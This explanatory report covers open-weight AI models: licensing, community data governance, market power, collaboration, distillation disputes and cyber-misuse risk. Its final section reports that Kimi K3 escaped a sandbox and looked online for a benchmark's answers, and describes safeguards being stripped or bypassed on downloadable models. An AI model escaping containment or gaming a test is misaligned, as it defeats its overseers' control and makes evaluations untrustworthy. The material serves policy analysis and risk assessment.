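Users have no say in what a company releases. In October 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open but kept its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang gave security and performance as the reasons. Smith and colleagues point out that developers also decide which values go into a model when they choose its training data and set limits on its answers. Users can change some of this by fine-tuning, but they take no part in the original choices.

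### Public and local models

Switzerland has tried to include more people by paying for a model with public money. Two universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 under Apache 2.0, in versions with 8 and 70 billion parameters. They published the weights, the training code, the data, and the programs that prepared the data. They left out material from websites that had opted out of AI training, including pages collected before the owner opted out.

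About 40% of Apertus's training data was in languages other than English. The data covered more than 1,000 languages, including Swiss German and Romansh, which has only tens of thousands of speakers. The developers reported that Apertus matched or beat comparable downloadable models on some multilingual tests, and that it translated between German and Romansh better than Llama 3.3. It was weaker at mathematics and programming. Kimi K3, which is much stronger at both, has 40 times as many parameters as the larger Apertus model.

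Apertus is unusually open about its training data. Mozilla checked 16 notable open releases in August 2026 and found none with the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires. Few countries could copy the Swiss approach in full, because the team had one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. But other countries can use the published data and code, and adapt the smaller version to their own languages at far lower cost.

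Smaller projects do without a supercomputer by limiting their scope. Lelapa AI, a South African company, built InkubaLM, a model for five African languages that has only 0.4 billion parameters. Its developers found that it beat many larger models at judging whether a text was positive or negative, and translated comparably to some of them.

The cassava diagnosis that Mozilla praises is narrower still. PlantVillage Nuru is an app of this kind. In tests its developers published in 2020, it was right about 65% of the time from a single leaf. Agricultural advisers were right 40 to 58% of the time and farmers 18 to 31%. When Nuru checked six leaves from a plant, its accuracy rose to between 74% and 88%.

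Nuru is more useful to a cassava farmer than any of the large language models in this comparison. But someone had to choose the crop, photograph thousands of leaves and have experts label them, and a farmer who grows something else has to wait for another project. Apertus can answer questions about any crop in any of its languages, but there is no assurance that its answers are right.

### Te Hiku Media's restricted licence

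Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, restricts its data in order to include people. In 2018 it asked speakers of te reo Māori to read sentences aloud on a website, and about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings to train speech recognition software, which it says transcribes te reo with 92% accuracy.

Te Hiku named its licence after *kaitiakitanga*, the Māori concept of guardianship. Te Hiku looks after the recordings on behalf of the people who made them and doesn't claim to own them. Others must ask to use the data, and Te Hiku agrees only to projects that respect Māori customs and benefit Māori.

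Te Hiku's leaders, Peter-Lucas Jones and Keoni Mahelona, explain this partly through history. Māori lost most of their land under colonial rule, and schools punished children for speaking te reo. Jones and Mahelona think outsiders could take data as they took land. If Te Hiku published its recordings openly, foreign technology companies would be best placed to profit, because they have the engineers and the computing power. They could sell speech services back to the people whose recorded voices were used to build them. Te Hiku turned down a company that wanted to buy its data.

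OpenAI released the weights of its speech model Whisper in 2022 under the MIT licence, so any Māori organisation may use them without asking. But OpenAI had trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet, including 1,381 hours of te reo Māori. Mahelona and colleagues objected that OpenAI had no right to treat Māori speech as free material. The permissive licence gave Māori access to the model but no say over the data used to train it.

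Open source advocates answer that requiring permission creates a gatekeeper, and that a student with no connections is more likely to give up than a company with lawyers. They add that recordings under incompatible terms are hard to combine, and that a language missing from public datasets may also be missing from the next generation of phones and search engines, which could hasten its decline. Mozilla's Common Voice project therefore publishes donated recordings in more than 100 languages with no conditions on their use. Te Hiku itself has benefited from openness, since it built its early speech recognition with DeepSpeech, Mozilla's open source software.

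Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, a model can be open source even if some of its training data can't be shared, as is the case with much Indigenous knowledge. Te Hiku could therefore keep the recordings private, describe them in detail, and release a model under Apache 2.0. This compromise would protect the voices of individual speakers, but a foreign company could still build a paid service on the model, which is what Te Hiku most wants to prevent.

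Lawyers at the University of Pretoria in South Africa took another approach with the Nwulite Obodo licence for African language data. Users in developing countries get broad permission, while users elsewhere must agree on some benefit for the community that supplied the data. The licence isn't open source because it treats people differently according to where they live. In practice, like the revenue thresholds of 2026, it requires more from the users most able to pay, but the benefit goes to the people who provided the data.

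Te Hiku's case is strongest on consent. The speakers gave their recordings to a community broadcaster for the good of the language, and nobody can take back a recording once companies have copied it. The case is weaker on who has the right to speak for Māori. A Māori programmer whom Te Hiku turned away would have nowhere else to get those recordings, and other Māori groups might prefer te reo to be in every commercial product as soon as possible.

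Te Hiku's terms are easier to enforce than Meta's or MiniMax's because Te Hiku never made the recordings publicly downloadable. It requires companies to apply so that the people who supplied the data can bargain with them. MiniMax also requires applications, from Europeans who want H3, but does so to reduce its own legal risk.

### Whether open models strengthen large companies

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West share Te Hiku's concern that large companies gain most from openness. In *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024), they accept that an open release can make AI more transparent and easier to reuse and extend, but deny that it spreads power by itself. Building and running large models also takes data, human labour, computing power and development software, and a few companies control most of these.

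They also argue that openness can strengthen those companies. Outsiders improve a free tool without pay and learn to work in the way it requires, which makes them likely customers for whatever the company sells alongside it. One example is TensorFlow, Google's free software for building AI models. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (Foster, 2025) quotes their point that Google designed TensorFlow to work easily with its own chips, which it rents out through its cloud business. Mark Zuckerberg has said Meta benefits similarly because open software often becomes an industry standard, and Meta can then add innovations to its products more easily. The three critics also think companies use the word "open" to win lighter regulation.

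Foster, at the University of Manchester, makes the argument using the theory of global value chains, which explains how a company that outsources production can still control its suppliers. Foster applies the theory to published research on language models and to the licences of nine model families released between 2022 and August 2025, without collecting new data. Foster then sorts the relationships between AI developers and the firms that use their models into five types.

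| Type | What the user firm gets | What keeps it dependent | Foster's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A finished product with AI inside | A service contract | John Deere's farm machinery |
| Captive platform | Paid access to a closed model | The developer holds the model, data and chips | GPT-5, Gemini |
| Open platform | A choice of models on one cloud service | The cloud company's computing power | Amazon Bedrock |
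| Controlled openness | Downloadable weights | Licence terms, missing data, lack of computing power | Llama, DeepSeek, Qwen |
| Openness | Weights, code and other tools under permissive terms | The high level of skill needed | BLOOM |

Foster calls the developers' motive "strategic market openness". Companies give away valuable parts of AI to help them set standards, attract customers or compete with a rival country. These motives will last, so Foster expects open releases to continue and perhaps expand.

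Foster's conclusion is more hopeful than that of Widder, Whittaker and West. When manufacturers outsourced work in earlier decades, they kept the most profitable stages, but some of the outsourced work later became profitable for the suppliers. AI developers are giving away something valuable from the start, so the firms that receive it may be able to learn more from it. Foster gives no examples of firms that have learned this way, and the categories need some care. BLOOM is in the most open group although its licence restricts use, while DeepSeek, which had already moved to the MIT licence, is one group lower.

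Usage figures from 2026 count against the idea that openness mainly protects established companies. Mozilla reports that on 3 August DeepSeek overtook Google, which had received the most requests on the OpenRouter marketplace for 51 weeks. Eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens there that month were downloadable. OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, so the rest of the market has probably changed less. Chinese companies built seven of the eight downloadable models, so power hasn't spread very widely.

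Meta's conduct further supports the critics. In August 2026 Zuckerberg argued that open source AI would prevent centralisation by giving more people access to advanced models, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*. Meta had returned to closed models before then and kept Muse Wonder closed two months later, and its customers could not prevent either decision.

TechCentral.ie also reports that Muse Spark Open is available through Google's and Amazon's clouds and through Nebius, a Dutch company in which Meta has invested heavily. Wang said that the centre of gravity of open source AI should stay in the United States, and that he would welcome Chinese developers using Meta's model. His position is very close to what Foster means by strategic market openness.

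Widder, Whittaker and West seem right that publishing weights does not change who controls chips, data and future models. Even Apertus ran on chips from a single company, Nvidia. Whether openness makes concentration worse depends on the alternative. A firm that builds on Llama is less dependent than one that builds on a closed model, because it can change hosts and keep the version it has. But free models from large companies may have discouraged governments from paying for more projects like Apertus, though there is little evidence either way.

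### A workshop on who should decide

Smith and colleagues asked a broader group what responsible openness should look like. Seventy-five people registered for their workshop: 41 from universities, 15 from non-profit groups, 11 from industry, seven from government and one from a foundation. Groups of seven to nine imagined a desirable world ten years ahead, listed actions that might bring it about, and drew up research questions. The organisers didn't seek consensus, because they thought it would suppress minority views. They later searched the notes for proposals that would be hard to carry out together.

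The participants largely agreed on the world they wanted, including shared prosperity and democratic control of AI. Their proposals for reaching it conflicted in four ways:

- Some valued openness in itself, while others valued it only when it served aims such as fairness. One proposal would shield open developers from liability, and another would hold developers liable for foreseeable harm.
- Some wanted more releases, and others wanted training and support so that people could use them.
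- One group's list declared openness "compulsory" but also wanted systems "closed when necessary to protect socially marginalized communities".
- Some expected openness to bring about shared control, while others thought its value depended on who built and governed the system.

Te Hiku's licence is a working example of the exception for marginalised communities. A rule requiring all data to be open would abolish the licence, so supporters of such a rule have to decide whether to allow such exceptions and who may claim them.

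The findings are a careful record of one discussion and don't measure wider opinion. Most participants lived in the United States, though some came from Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria and Europe. The researcher who led the analysis had also helped to run the event. Widder is one of the paper's many authors, so the paper's agreement with his earlier argument isn't independent support for it. The authors call for more participants from low- and middle-income countries.

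They also conclude that the disagreement is useful to companies. Respectable values can justify almost any degree of openness, so a company can choose the degree that suits its business and then cite the values that fit. MiniMax defends the exclusions in H3's licence by citing child protection, copyright and respect for local law. All three are good reasons for caution, and the company loses no customers for its paid service by acting on them.

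## Collaboration and what outsiders can contribute

A programmer who finds a fault in an open source program can correct a few lines and send them to the maintainers. They read the change, test it, and add it to the version everyone uses. Thousands of strangers can improve the same program this way because each change is short and a person can read it.

Engineers can't tell what a change to a model's weights does by reading the new numbers, so they would have to test the whole model again for every outside contribution. Someone who fine-tunes DeepSeek-R1 on legal documents, for example, might slightly change billions of weights, improving some abilities and breaking others. Contributions can also interfere with each other, because a team that improves the model's knowledge of law and a team that improves its Swahili will have changed many of the same weights. DeepSeek has little reason to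 take on this work when it will soon train a successor, so outsiders publish their own versions instead of changing the original. Developers mostly get back test results, bug reports, tools and research papers, which they can use in the next model.

### What each kind of work needs

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes needs the weights, the deployment code and a licence that allows changes. Someone who compresses the model needs the same things, though compression usually involves no training.

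Merging combines the weights of existing models. The simplest method averages them. Suppose two teams fine-tune the same base model, and a weight that started at 0.40 ends up at 0.46 in one version and 0.38 in the other. An equal merge sets it to 0.42. More generally, the merged weight is *a* × *w*₁ + (1 − *a*) × *w*₂, where *w*₁ and *w*₂ are the two versions' values and *a* is the share given to the first. Averaging often works for models fine-tuned from the same base, because each weight still has a similar function in both. If the two models were trained separately from scratch, the merged model usually outputs nonsense.

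Another method joins whole layers, the successive stages of a model's calculation. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) combined layers from two versions of Llama 2, one taken directly after its initial training on text and the other further adjusted to behave as a chatbot, and did the same with Qwen 2.5. The experiment needed no further training, but it needed both versions, so outsiders cannot do the same with a model whose developer publishes only the chatbot, whatever the licence allows.

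Testers can learn a lot through a paid service, but weights let them compare models number by number. In September 2024 the model Reflection-70B attracted attention as a breakthrough in fine-tuning. *modelDNA* (2026) recounts that volunteers compared its weights with those of other models and found that the claims didn't hold up. People who write tools such as vLLM mainly need to know a model's structure and file format.

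All of this is possible without the training code or data, but outsiders need them to retrain a model, search its sources or trace an answer to the documents behind it. StarCoder, a code-writing model, came with its training data and a search tool, so a programmer can check whether the model has copied somebody's file and what licence that file carries. Nobody outside DeepSeek could build the same tool for R1, because its training data is unpublished.

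Companies that build on a model may need information about its training data for legal reasons. The Open Source Initiative's *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) lists data protection, copyright and deliberately poisoned data among the things they have to check. This information has become harder to find. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that models with available training data fell from 79.3% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Part of the drop probably reflects a change in what people download, since small models for classifying text dominated the earlier period.

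### Millions of models, many with unknown parents

Hugging Face hosted 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, according to *modelDNA*. Many are versions of somebody else's model, but nobody knows exactly how many, because naming the parent model is optional. *modelDNA* cites an earlier count in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent.

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces the recorded family trees among 1.86 million models. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1 and contains 146 descendants over five generations. Granite 3.1 has 18 direct children, five of them fine-tuned versions and 13 compressed copies. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, have children of their own.

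Many people get a company's model from a volunteer or a small firm that has compressed it to fit their machine. Longpre and colleagues found that, among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the lmstudio-community account had the most downloads, with 16.4% of the total compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Lmstudio-community repackages other developers' models for home computers.

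Counting repositories overstates how much collaboration there is, because most published models have hardly any users. Longpre and colleagues found that more than half of the 1.88 million models on the site had fewer than 200 downloads each, and that together these models accounted for only 2.4% of all downloads.

Laufer and colleagues also compared child models with their parents. The child models tended to move from many languages towards English only, and their documentation got shorter. Their licences moved from restrictive to permissive, sometimes against the parent's terms. Changing the label doesn't remove the parent licence's restrictions, so a user who trusts the label may inherit duties without knowing it.

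### A merge, a dataset and a third model

Suppose two groups fine-tune the same Apache-licensed model. A university improves the model's medical knowledge and publishes the result, Model A, under Apache 2.0. A company improves the model's translation and publishes Model B under its own licence, which Apache 2.0 allows for modified versions. The company copies the product label, the revenue threshold and the acceptable-use policy from Meta's terms for Muse Spark Open. Lambert notes that all three extend to outputs and derivatives.

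Another team averages Models A and B to make Model C. It has C answer 100,000 medical questions in several languages, then trains Model D on the answers. Model D is a small model for phones that starts from a different Apache-licensed base.

| Product | Duties from A (Apache 2.0) | Duties from B (restrictive) |
|---|---|---|
| Model C | Pass on the licence and notices, and mark changed files | All of B's terms |
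| The 100,000 answers | None | B's terms, because they extend to outputs |
| Model D | None, though D's own base model has the usual notice duties | Uncertain |

The team can meet both sets of terms for Model C by distributing it under B's licence and keeping the Apache notices. It can't release C under Apache 2.0 alone, because that would give recipients freedoms the company never granted. Reducing B's share of the merge to 10% wouldn't help, since none of the terms depends on the proportion. If A had been under the GPL, which forbids extra restrictions, the team would have had no lawful way to distribute C. All of this assumes that weights can be copyrighted, which American courts may well reject.

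Model D contains no weights from A or B. The company could still argue that D is a derivative of B, or that the team broke its contract by ignoring the terms attached to the answers. The contract claim would work only against people who agreed to B's terms, as the team probably did when it downloaded B.

The company is also more likely to find out about C than about D. *modelDNA* estimates how much each model contributed to a merge from a sample of the merged model's weights, and its developers checked the method against merges with published recipes. Training on another model's answers leaves no such pattern in the weights. The simplest solution is for the team to have only A answer the questions. The translations would be worse, but the team would owe the company nothing for D.

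### Three ways of organising the work

The main alternative to improving a finished model is to help make it. BigScience and its successor BigCode invited outsiders to help before training began. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, makes the OLMo models itself but publishes everything. Companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish weights once their models are finished.

| Project | Main products | Who decided | Who paid | What has become of it |
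|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigScience | BLOOM | Volunteer working groups, coordinated by Hugging Face | The French state, Hugging Face and the volunteers' employers | The workshop ended in 2022, and BLOOM is still available |
| BigCode | The Stack (a dataset) and StarCoder | Working groups, with a committee led by ServiceNow and Hugging Face as the last resort | ServiceNow, Hugging Face and volunteers | It released StarCoder2 in 2024 |
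| OLMo | Models with their data, code and training records | Ai2 | Ai2, American public programmes and Nvidia | Ai2 released Olmo 3 in 2025 |
| Company releases | The strongest downloadable models | The company | The company and its investors | New versions appear every few months, but the company may close them |

BigScience brought together more than a thousand researchers in 2021 and 2022. They trained BLOOM, which has 176 billion parameters and covers 46 human languages, on a French public supercomputer. The volunteers chose sources for each language, and they, rather than a company's lawyers, wrote the use restrictions in the licence.

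BigCode borrowed the model for a project on programming, which Hughes, de Vries and colleagues (2023) describe in *The BigCode Project Governance Card*. By May 2023 the project had 675 participants, with research members from 62 countries. Applicants needed a professional research background, so the project was open to many researchers but not to the public. Working groups settled most questions. The steering committee, led by one person from the software company ServiceNow and one from Hugging Face, broke ties.

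The community's influence is clearest in the training data. BigCode collected only code under permissive licences and tried to avoid licences that require attribution, because a model can't reliably credit the programmers whose code it was trained on. BigCode also built a website where programmers could look for their code and ask for its removal. By the time StarCoder's training data was ready, 44 people had opted out.

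That number is weak evidence of consent, since programmers could opt out only if they had heard about the project. BigCode also consulted 50 people, mostly from North America and Europe, and none of those interviewed wanted to opt out. Some who did opt out thought that BigCode should have asked for permission first, or that using their code without payment was unfair. Permissive licences had also let others copy their code into new repositories, which removal requests might not cover.

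StarCoder matched or beat an earlier OpenAI coding model that was available only as a service. ServiceNow and Hugging Face contributed the equivalent of six full-time employees, and volunteers gave at least as much time. But the volunteers couldn't supply the 512 data-centre chips used to train StarCoder, which were part of a Hugging Face cluster. The companies that supplied the chips also led the committee that made the final decisions.

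Ai2 doesn't share decisions in this way, but outsiders can do more with what it releases. It publishes snapshots of OLMo from different points in training, so a researcher can return to one, change the data, and see the effect. Public support covers part of the cost. For Olmo 3, the team used millions of chip-hours on the American government's Frontier supercomputer, plus cloud credits from a public research programme, to generate training examples, according to *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* in Lambert's newsletter and podcast, *Interconnects*. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to Ai2's open models. Staff can leave even when funding is secure. Lambert, who worked on OLMo, had left Ai2 by mid-2026, as he explained in *Interconnects*.

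Company releases provide the strongest models, which is probably what matters most to a business that only wants to fine-tune one, but outsiders have no influence over the training. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* attributes this to the costs of hardware and energy, which are far higher relative to labour than in traditional open source software. Programmers could build Linux by giving their time, but a group that wants to train a large model needs someone with a data centre, who will usually want to make the main decisions.

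BigCode gave outsiders the most influence but restricted harmful uses of StarCoder. Ai2 releases OLMo's complete files under a permissive licence, but it alone decides how to make the model. A government that wants more collaboration therefore has to choose whether to fund outsiders' participation, the publication of complete files, or both, because requiring a permissive licence would not provide either.

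### Distillation as ordinary research

Training Model D on C's answers is distillation, which developers do constantly. Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) found it in the training recipes of many of that year's leading models. A developer often uses a large model to write examples for a smaller one, and can also have a strong model grade answers or clean up raw data.

Researchers depend on models they don't own to build new ones. Lambert writes in *The distillation panic* (Interconnects) that Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese downloadable models, and that Ai2 distilled OLMo from a mixture of open and closed ones. Even a model with all its data published can therefore depend partly on a closed model that outsiders can't inspect.

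The terms on a model's outputs can also affect whether other companies may distill it. Thinking Machines trained its model Inkling partly on outputs from Moonshot's Kimi. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that an American company could do this lawfully with a Chinese model, while the terms of GPT and Claude prohibit using their outputs this way.

Closed developers had rarely enforced such bans. Lambert knew of only one prominent case before 2026 in which a developer had restricted corporate accounts. These developers also rely on contracts, as *Distilling the arguments down* observes, and have mostly avoided intellectual property claims. Monash Lens' *AI distillation and the law* explains that copyright is a poor fit because it protects expression but not methods of operation. Someone who distils a model studies its behaviour from outside, much like an engineer who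 takes a rival's product apart.

### The accusations of 2026

The dispute became much more serious in February 2026, when OpenAI told a US House of Representatives committee that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American models, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it doesn't sell access to in China. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek, and said it had traced account data to particular researchers at DeepSeek and senior staff at Moonshot. None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed published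 *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

Anthropic argued on national security grounds that a distilled model can acquire a dangerous ability without the original model's safeguards, and that a Chinese developer can use distillation to make up for the advanced chips it can't get under American export rules.

Lambert accepts that the companies abused the service but doubts that they gained as much as Anthropic implies. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect. He estimates that the exchanges by Moonshot and MiniMax contained 150 to 400 billion tokens, enough to improve a model meaningfully. Olmo 3's comparable set of examples had 20 billion tokens.

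That judgement about DeepSeek soon looked out of date. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed more than 12.1 million exchanges to DeepSeek over 14 days in July. The daily average was several times DeepSeek's February total. The report also attributed more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot and 151 million to Alibaba between May and July. By Lambert's method, Alibaba's exchanges would contain roughly 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. These exchanges may not all have been training data, since Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returning the answers.

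The volume of exchanges still doesn't show how much they improved the Chinese models. In *How distillation is used today*, Lambert argues that distillation is contributing less as developers spend more on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its own attempts. Another model's answers can't replace those attempts. He adds that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that Claude Fable 5 probably came out too late to have helped with Kimi K3. Anthropic counters that its own experiments produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than these companies had collected. Both have a stake in the dispute, because Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and Lambert has built models by distillation.

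The US government sided with Anthropic. On 8 September, three agencies accused six Chinese companies of running distillation campaigns since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. China's commerce ministry called the claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). China also threatened countermeasures if Washington tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

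### What the two sides disagree about

The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Anthropic and the American agencies call distillation a legitimate technique. The July 2026 industry letter in favour of downloadable models, reproduced in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), defends distillation but calls unlawful extraction from closed models a legitimate concern. Lambert would call the false accounts and tricks "jailbreaking or abuse" rather than distillation.

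Amodei, Lambert and Sokhansanj disagree about how far the law should go in restricting distillation. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a ban on "industrial-scale distillation operations", according to the Hindustan Times. Lambert fears that a hasty law would also catch universities and start-ups, or make it risky to use any Chinese model that might have been trained on Claude's outputs. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) wants policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they restrict it.

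A university group that pays for Claude under its own name and publishes a small model trained on the answers is a harder case than a network of false accounts. Anthropic defines illicit distillation as covert, unauthorised and on an industrial scale, so the group's work would fall outside the definition, though it might still breach a ban on competing models. American developers have done similar things. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

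Critics also accuse the American side of hypocrisy. Klaassen (2026), in *The AI Model Distillation Paradox*, notes that on 1 September the US Justice Department supported OpenAI against the New York Times, arguing that training on copyrighted text is fair use. A week later the government condemned Chinese companies for training on American models' text. The comparison is a good argument against the view that learning from a model's outputs is wrong in itself, but it does little to defend using false accounts or passing customers' private requests to another company without telling them.

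Someone also has to pay for the models that outsiders build on. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* points out that if the accusations are true, open models have been "hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Part of the explanation is that Chinese developers have fewer advanced chips, and Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* describes one team that tried Chinese data suppliers and found their work too poor to use. But the closed labs still have to pay to train the next Claude or GPT. A ban on using their models to train rivals doesn't recover that cost once the results are in a downloadable model, because a company that learns from Kimi has no contract with Anthropic covering Moonshot's conduct.

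Anthropic has since turned to technical measures. EconoTimes reports that, according to early results Anthropic published in October, the company's new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If the safeguards hold, the next Chinese models may show how much their developers relied on Claude. But the US government also tightened its chip rules that autumn, so it will be hard to tell which measure caused any slowdown.

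## Risks of a release that cannot be undone

When Anthropic restored Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, it added safeguards that sent some cybersecurity questions to a weaker model. The change reached every customer at once, including those who didn't want it. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 the same month. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) recounts how Moonshot drew scrutiny in August after K3 escaped from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and looked online for a benchmark's answers. Moonshot could correct the behaviour in its own service and in later models, but not in the copies of K3 that other people already had.

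### What the developer gives up

The developer of a closed model can withdraw it, monitor how people use it, update it for everyone, and decide which safeguards apply. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that a developer permanently loses these options once it publishes the weights. If Moonshot published a safer version of K3, users could keep running the original, and those using it to commit crimes would have a reason to do so.

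A release that cannot be undone lets a hospital keep using a model after the developer retires it or a government orders a suspension. The developer cannot give hospitals this independence without also giving it to criminals.

Developers train a chatbot to decline certain requests, and they run separate programs that screen questions and answers and flag suspicious accounts. When developers release the model's weights, those programs stay on their own computers. The trained refusals are part of the weights, but people who download the weights can often remove the refusals. When AISI tested two Chinese downloadable models on hacking tasks, refusals hardly slowed its work.

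Some models have weak safeguards to begin with. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts but failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, so the comparison needs some caution.

Safeguards on closed models fail too, as Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5 in June. But Anthropic could switch Fable off and add new filters. Z.ai can't do either for the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have downloaded.

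### What a licence can do about misuse

A use restriction does very little against a determined criminal. Someone who is prepared to break into a bank's network and risk prison won't worry about breaching a contract with Moonshot, which probably wouldn't find out anyway.

Lawful hosts have more reason to comply because they operate in public. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) names seven platforms that offer the model as a service, including Groq, Fireworks AI and Together AI. If the licence forbids a use, these companies can also ban it in their own terms, screen requests and close accounts. Someone who can't run the model themselves then faces roughly the same controls as on a closed service.

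How many people this affects depends on the hardware. K3 needs at least eight data-centre chips, so a small-time fraudster would probably have to rent them. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, but Meta says it runs on two Apple desktop computers with 512 gigabytes of memory each. Those are expensive, but a criminal group could afford them, and no hosting company would be monitoring how the group used the model.

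A developer could go further and write a licence that requires every host to screen for misuse. The security review in GLM-5.3's licence is a step in that direction, but it applies only to hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue.

Whether a developer publishes a model's weights affects the risk of criminal misuse much more than whether the licence is permissive or restrictive. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets anyone use the weights, but a criminal would use them even without permission.

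### Marginal risk

People can also do harm with closed models, search engines and textbooks. Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds to what was already possible:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose criminals cause $10 million of damage a year with existing tools. A better model comes out, they all switch to it, and the damage rises to $11 million a year. The marginal risk is $1 million a year, although the new model played a part in all $11 million. Counting the crimes that involve a model can therefore greatly overstate how much harm its release added.

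How much risk a release adds depends on what it is compared with. Moonshot said that it aimed not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. It compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months. But criminals can't use those models freely, because the developers screen requests and ban accounts. The best model that anyone can already download is a better baseline. On Moonshot's own hacking test, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash solved 85.7% of the tasks and K3.1 Pro solved 81%, so K3.1 Pro added little by that measure.

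Judging each release by its marginal risk has a weakness when many developers do it. K3 had solved only a third of the same tasks, but by early November, after Moonshot had published K3.1 Pro's weights, two downloadable models could solve more than 80%. Each developer can truthfully say that its model adds little risk beyond a rival's, while the total risk rises quickly. Nobody can withdraw the earlier models, so the baseline never falls. Marginal risk is a fair way to judge one release, but a government that used no other test could approve many small increases that add up to a risk it would have refused at the start.

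### How far downloadable models trail in hacking

AISI published its estimate of the cyber gap in July 2026. It gave downloadable and closed models the same tasks, looked for a closed model that performed similarly to each downloadable one, and counted the months between their releases.

Its main test had 70 short tasks in areas such as finding software flaws, reverse engineering and cryptography. Eighteen needed only a general technical background, while the eight hardest were meant for people with at least ten years' experience in security. Each model got five attempts at each task.

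AISI also used cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish without help. One of these, The Last Ones, has about 20 computers and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Similar to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released 4 months earlier | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
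| The Last Ones | Similar to Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier |
| Estimated cost of one full run on a range | $46 (about $85 for either Opus model) | $1.19 |

The overall estimate of four to seven months is for GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models. For most of 2025, the estimate was six to ten months. V4-Pro was further behind on the range.

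AISI gives the range results less weight because it had few ranges and couldn't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The simulated networks also had no defenders trying to stop the attack. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the downloadable models, so they may be slightly closer than the estimate suggests.

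On the short tasks that both models solved every time, V4-Pro cost 28 cents per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore use V4-Pro against more than 40 times as many targets.

In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its July estimate whether downloadable models would repeat those jumps. Later tests suggest they were getting closer. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 on a simulated network attack. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks if someone directed it and gave it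 a way in. NIST, the standards agency that runs CAISI, says K3's overall cyber score is less certain than other models' because it comes from a single set of 41 tasks.

GLM-5.3 followed in late August. Fasano and colleagues group it with Mythos Preview among the models that can build a complete working attack by themselves, though one may be better at it than the other. If the two are roughly comparable, the gap was still about five months after the April jump.

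Defenders can use this time. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected security teams, who found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The makers of that software then had to fix the flaws, and their customers had to install the fixes, before a model with weak safeguards could find the same flaws. A large software company can do a lot in five months, but many hospitals and small firms take much longer to install fixes, and some run software that nobody maintains any more.

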